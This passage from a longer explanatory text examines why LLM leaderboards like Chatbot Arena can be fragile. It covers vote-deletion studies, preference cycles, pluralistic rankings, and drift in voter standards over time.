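A ranking has converged when further votes of the same kind would no longer change it. Even then, it can hide disagreement between groups of voters, and it can depend on a few odd votes or on the choice of formula. In RSI Arena, the size of the leader's advantage depended on whether the scores included a correction for style, and more votes would not have shown which version was right. The order a ranking converges to can also change while the votes come in.

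### Deleting a few chosen votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) at MIT and IBM tested how few votes must be removed to change the top of several public leaderboards. They used an approximation to look for the most damaging votes to delete, because there are far too many possible sets of votes to try them all.

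Their program fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and picks two models on either side of a boundary, such as first and second place, starting with the closest pair. For each vote, it estimates how much the gap between the two would change without that vote. It then deletes the votes that do most to keep the current order, refits the scores, and checks whether the two models have swapped. Because of the refit, every reported swap is certain. But the search can miss votes that matter only in combination, so a smaller set of deletions may also produce the swap.

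A vote's influence depends mainly on how surprising it is. Deleting a loss raises a model's score by about 174 × p / (total information in its votes), where p is the model's predicted chance of winning that vote. A loss to a very weak model, where p might be 0.95, has almost twice the effect of a loss to an equal, where p is 0.5. But if a model has 4,000 votes that average 0.2 units of information each, deleting one such upset raises its score by only about 0.2 points.

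In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for C++ projects for a student's CV. (The paper is inconsistent about which preview led, but the one that lost these votes must have been second, because deleting a model's losses can only raise its score.) GPT-5.1 judged that a typical user would prefer the GPT-4 answer in both cases. The test is severe because it removes only the runner-up's losses to weaker models, and the leader probably had a few such losses too.

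On the same board, changing the top three took 29 deletions, changing the top five took 3, and changing the top ten or the top 20 took only 1. The next table shows how many deletions changed first place on each board, with two sports for comparison.

| Board | Judges | Votes or games deleted | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
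| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, the sturdiest, has 80 carefully written questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that this explains its sturdiness, but expert judges can't be the whole reason, because the version with an AI judge was sturdy too. MT-bench also has only six models, so each takes part in about a third of the votes, compared with less than one in 20 on Chatbot Arena. Reversing the same gap therefore takes a larger share of the votes. This accounts for roughly a factor of seven, out of a nearly 800-fold difference between the two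 boards. Most of the rest probably comes from the size of the gap between first and second place.

Another of their tests supports this. When they removed all votes involving the Chatbot Arena runner-up, which left the third-placed model as the leader's closest rival, the number of deletions needed rose from two to 38. It rose to 63 when they removed the models in second to fifth place.

### Chosen deletions and chance

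Huang and colleagues also deleted votes at random. The Chatbot Arena leader kept first place in 77 of 100 runs when they deleted 1% of the votes, and in 97% of runs when they deleted 0.1%. A random 1% deletion typically shifts the gap between two models by a tenth of its standard error, so a leader that keeps first place 77% of the time is only about 0.07 standard errors ahead. The 0.1% deletions imply a lead of about 0.06 standard errors. With a lead that small, the chance that the leader was the better model was about 53%. An ordinary 95% interval for the gap would have shown how small the lead was without any deletions.

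On every other board, the leader stayed first in all 100 runs, but this is weak evidence that it is the better model. A leader 0.3 standard errors ahead would usually stay first in every run too, even though it has a 62% chance of being the better model.

Deleting chosen votes can show that a statistically significant lead depends on a very small share of the votes, as it often will on a large leaderboard. Suppose two models have n direct votes and the lead is just significant at the 5% level. The leader then has 1.96√n more wins than the runner-up, so deleting that many of its wins erases the lead. With 10,000 votes that is 196 deletions, or 2% of the votes. With a million it is 1,960, or 0.2%.

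Collecting more votes doesn't fix this. If the true gap is 10 points, the better model wins 51.4% of the direct votes, and deleting 2.9% of the votes, all from those it won, erases its lead whether there are a thousand votes or a billion. That share depends only on the gap. It shows how much the result relies on every vote being a genuine judgement of the kind the leaderboard is meant to measure. If an unknown 3% of votes come from careless or unusual voters who happen to favour one model, a 10-point lead means little, and score intervals don't account for that.

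The same applies to rankings that already take intervals into account. Arena's rule for a model's best possible rank allows several models to share first place, and 29 deletions were enough to change which Chatbot Arena models shared it. On WebDev Arena, where one model held first place alone under this rule, changing the group in first place took 160 deletions. A model usually lies close to the cutoff for sharing first place, so a small change in that group is less serious than a new leader.

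A similarly small number of votes cast to manipulate a leaderboard can change its top ranks. Huang and colleagues cite research in which adding a few hundred votes to 1.7 million real ones did so.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Deletions can overturn a correct order, but in other cases no correct order exists. Suppose a third of voters care most about accuracy and prefer A to B to C. Another third want short answers and prefer B to C to A. The rest want a friendly tone and prefer C to A to B. Every voter is consistent, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that AI judges produce cycles in the same way, because a single model behaves like a mixture of several consistent orderings.

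If the three pairs get equal numbers of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same score, which is a fair summary. But suppose A–B and B–C get 1,000 votes each and C–A gets only 100. The fit then puts A 90 points above B and B 90 points above C, so A scores 180 points above C even though C beats it two times out of three. B comes first if A and B are the rarely matched pair instead, and C comes first if B and C are. Multiplying all the vote counts by 100 leaves these scores unchanged and makes their intervals ten times narrower.

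Arena's reweighting of battles would restore the three-way tie, but the ranking would still depend on which other models are on the list, even with the votes among the original three unchanged. If a developer adds an exact copy of B, A beats two models and loses to one, so it moves into first place. Adding a copy of C instead would put B first.

The ranking also depends on the formula. Suppose A beats B with 51% of votes, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 55%. With equal votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry order is B, A, C, while the order that contradicts the fewest votes is B, C, A. Both are reasonable summaries of the same preferences, and they would still differ however many votes were collected at these rates.

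Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, whose sorting method appeared in the replays, looked for cycles in three datasets by drawing an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair of models. In the LMArena and PPE votes, they found many groups in which the arrows lead from any model to any other and back again. Every possible order of such a group contradicts at least one majority. The UltraFeedback arrows were much closer to a simple list. One AI judge rated all of UltraFeedback, so a mixture of tastes was less likely there, and its models were also further apart.

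Many of these cycles may be noise from small samples, since three equally strong models form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. More votes would remove the accidental cycles and leave the real ones.

HodgeRank, a method designed to handle cyclic preferences, didn't produce a better ranking either. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried it on three datasets, its ranking never agreed with more of the votes than the Bradley–Terry ranking did.

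*Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports a similar result for a different kind of misfit. In 1.8 million Arena votes, results between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted, and results between different sizes from one generation were 1.26 times as decisive. Correcting for this improved predictions of new votes but barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The standard formula can therefore be wrong about particular pairs and still give a good overall ranking. These errors matter mostly at the top, where a few points decide which model is first.

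### A stable order that leaves voters out

Even without cycles, a single ranking may serve some voters badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. Sixty per cent of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The first group is the majority on every pair of models, so the Bradley–Terry order matches theirs. Someone from the second group who tries the top three will get the three models they like least.

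Their second example has ten equal groups of users with various rankings. The votes for each pair of models split as before, so the leaderboard is identical, but now every user's favourite is in the top three. No number of separate pairwise votes can distinguish these two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general proof that such votes can't reveal the different types of voter behind them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. This is a reason to collect multiway votes, apart from speed. Several pairwise votes from the same person can serve the same purpose if the site records who cast them.

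Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a standard called local stability from the theory of committee elections. A top k is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to all k of its members. A whole ranking is locally stable if its top k is stable at every k. In the 60/40 example, the top three is unstable because 40% of users, more than one-third, prefer f to all of a, b and c. Moving f to second place fixes the problem at every k, because each user's favourite is then in the top two.

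The new list ranks f ahead of b, even though 60 per cent of users prefer b to f. Second place now goes to the model that most helps the people whom the first one doesn't suit, rather than to the second-best model for the average voter. That makes sense for a shortlist, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know which of two models most people prefer.

To see whether this matters in practice, Haghtalab and colleagues built a simulation from the 140,000 LMArena votes. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking of the 20 highest-rated models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user belongs to one category and has a personal ranking that varies randomly around that category's ranking. They then fitted a single Bradley–Terry ranking to 19 million votes from 100,000 simulated users, each of whom compared all 190 pairs of models.

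The order had converged, since it was the same in all five repeats, but some cutoffs still failed the test. With the least variation among users in each category, the top four and the top five were both unstable, so more than a quarter of users preferred some excluded model to all of the top four. With moderate variation, only the top five was unstable, and with the most variation, every cutoff passed.

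The excluded model was almost certainly the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It came first in the two largest categories, which hold 30% of the users, but sixth overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, so many of the users who were left out would have found a later version of their favourite at the top. Local stability counts how many people prefer an excluded model, but doesn't measure how much they would lose without it.

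The simulation also makes tastes look more fixed than they probably are. The share of users in a category who agree on the order of any two neighbours in its ranking is 91% in the setting with the least variation, 67% in the moderate setting and 53% in the setting with the most. The last setting is closest to a real leaderboard, where votes between neighbours are nearly even, and the Bradley–Terry order passed in that setting. The example with six models proves that a converged ranking can fail a large minority, but the simulation is weaker evidence that Arena's ranking does.

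### What a pluralistic ranking costs

Haghtalab and colleagues propose an alternative that builds the list in rounds. The software first selects models that suit as many users as possible. It then samples new users, has each one compare some models, and sets aside the users whom the current list already represents well. It chooses the next models for the remaining users and repeats the process.

One version assembles the ranking in blocks of increasing size, and the other adds one model at a time. Both were locally stable at every cutoff in the LMArena simulation. The mathematical guarantee is far weaker than this result. For a single top k, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to a little over 16/k, which is more than 100% for a top ten. For a full ranking, the block version's guarantee is about four times looser, and the one-at-a-time version has no strong guarantee.

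Each person has to make many comparisons. In one run, the block version sampled 39,080 users, who made a median of 24 comparisons and a maximum of 95. The other version sampled 74,150 users, with a median of five and a maximum of 45. Based on these medians, the two runs used at least 470,000 and 185,000 votes, respectively, for only 20 models. Arena's first 240,000 votes came from about 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. A site like Arena would have to persuade visitors to stay much longer and choose each person's next pair based on their earlier answers.

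The method also assumes that a person who prefers one model to another always will. Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences change with the question. A simpler remedy is to publish a separate ranking for each kind of task, but each ranking then gets only a fraction of the votes and converges more slowly.

### When old votes measure something else

All of this assumes that voters' preferences stay the same while votes accumulate, but they may change on a board that runs for years. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models that could not have changed, such as dated versions and models with published weights.

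For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17% over the whole period and rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The increase remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, difficulty and content of the prompts. They conclude that people's standards rose as better models appeared. Across the whole site, the share hardly changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%, although the models of August 2024 were 220 points ahead of those of May 2023 and would have beaten them about 78% of the time.

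The order of the models was much more stable, and there is no sign that stricter voters changed it. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner showed no trend. That result is still consistent with an average shift of about 13 Elo points over the period, and pairs that moved in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

"Both are bad" votes can compress the scores if the software counts them as ties. Suppose one model wins 64% of the votes that have a winner. When the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the fitted gap between the two models shrinks from 84 points to 76, even though neither the models nor the voters' preference between them has changed.

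A change in the mix of prompts can reverse the order of two models. If model A is 60 points better than B at coding and 20 points worse at everything else, B leads by about 4 points overall when coding makes up 20% of the prompts. When coding rises to 40%, A leads by about 12. The table shows what a fit to their direct votes would give on average.

| Votes in the fit | Estimated lead of A | 95% interval |
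|---|---|---|
| 10,000 old | −4 points | ±7 |
| 10,000 old and 10,000 new | +4 | ±5 |
| 100,000 old and 100,000 new | +4 | ±1.5 |
| 10,000 new | +12 | ±7 |

The third row has by far the most votes and the narrowest interval, but its estimate of the current gap is off by 8 points. It reflects a mix of prompts that doesn't match what visitors sent in either period. Discarding the old votes makes the estimate less precise at first, because there are few new ones. In this example, with 10,000 old votes, the new votes alone give the better estimate once there are about 500 of them.

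The models can change as well. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in March and June 2023, under the same name. If a leaderboard pools votes from before and after such an update, the score describes neither version. Retirement causes a related problem, because a retired model was judged by earlier voters, on earlier prompts, than its newest rivals were.

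An operator can check for drift by keeping a few unchanged models in the battles and fitting the ratings separately for each period. If the gap between two of these models changes by more than chance would explain, the voters or the prompts have changed. The check needs many votes, because even with 2,000 direct votes between the two models in each period, the change in their gap is uncertain by about ±22 points. At that size, the check would often miss the 16-point shift in the coding example.
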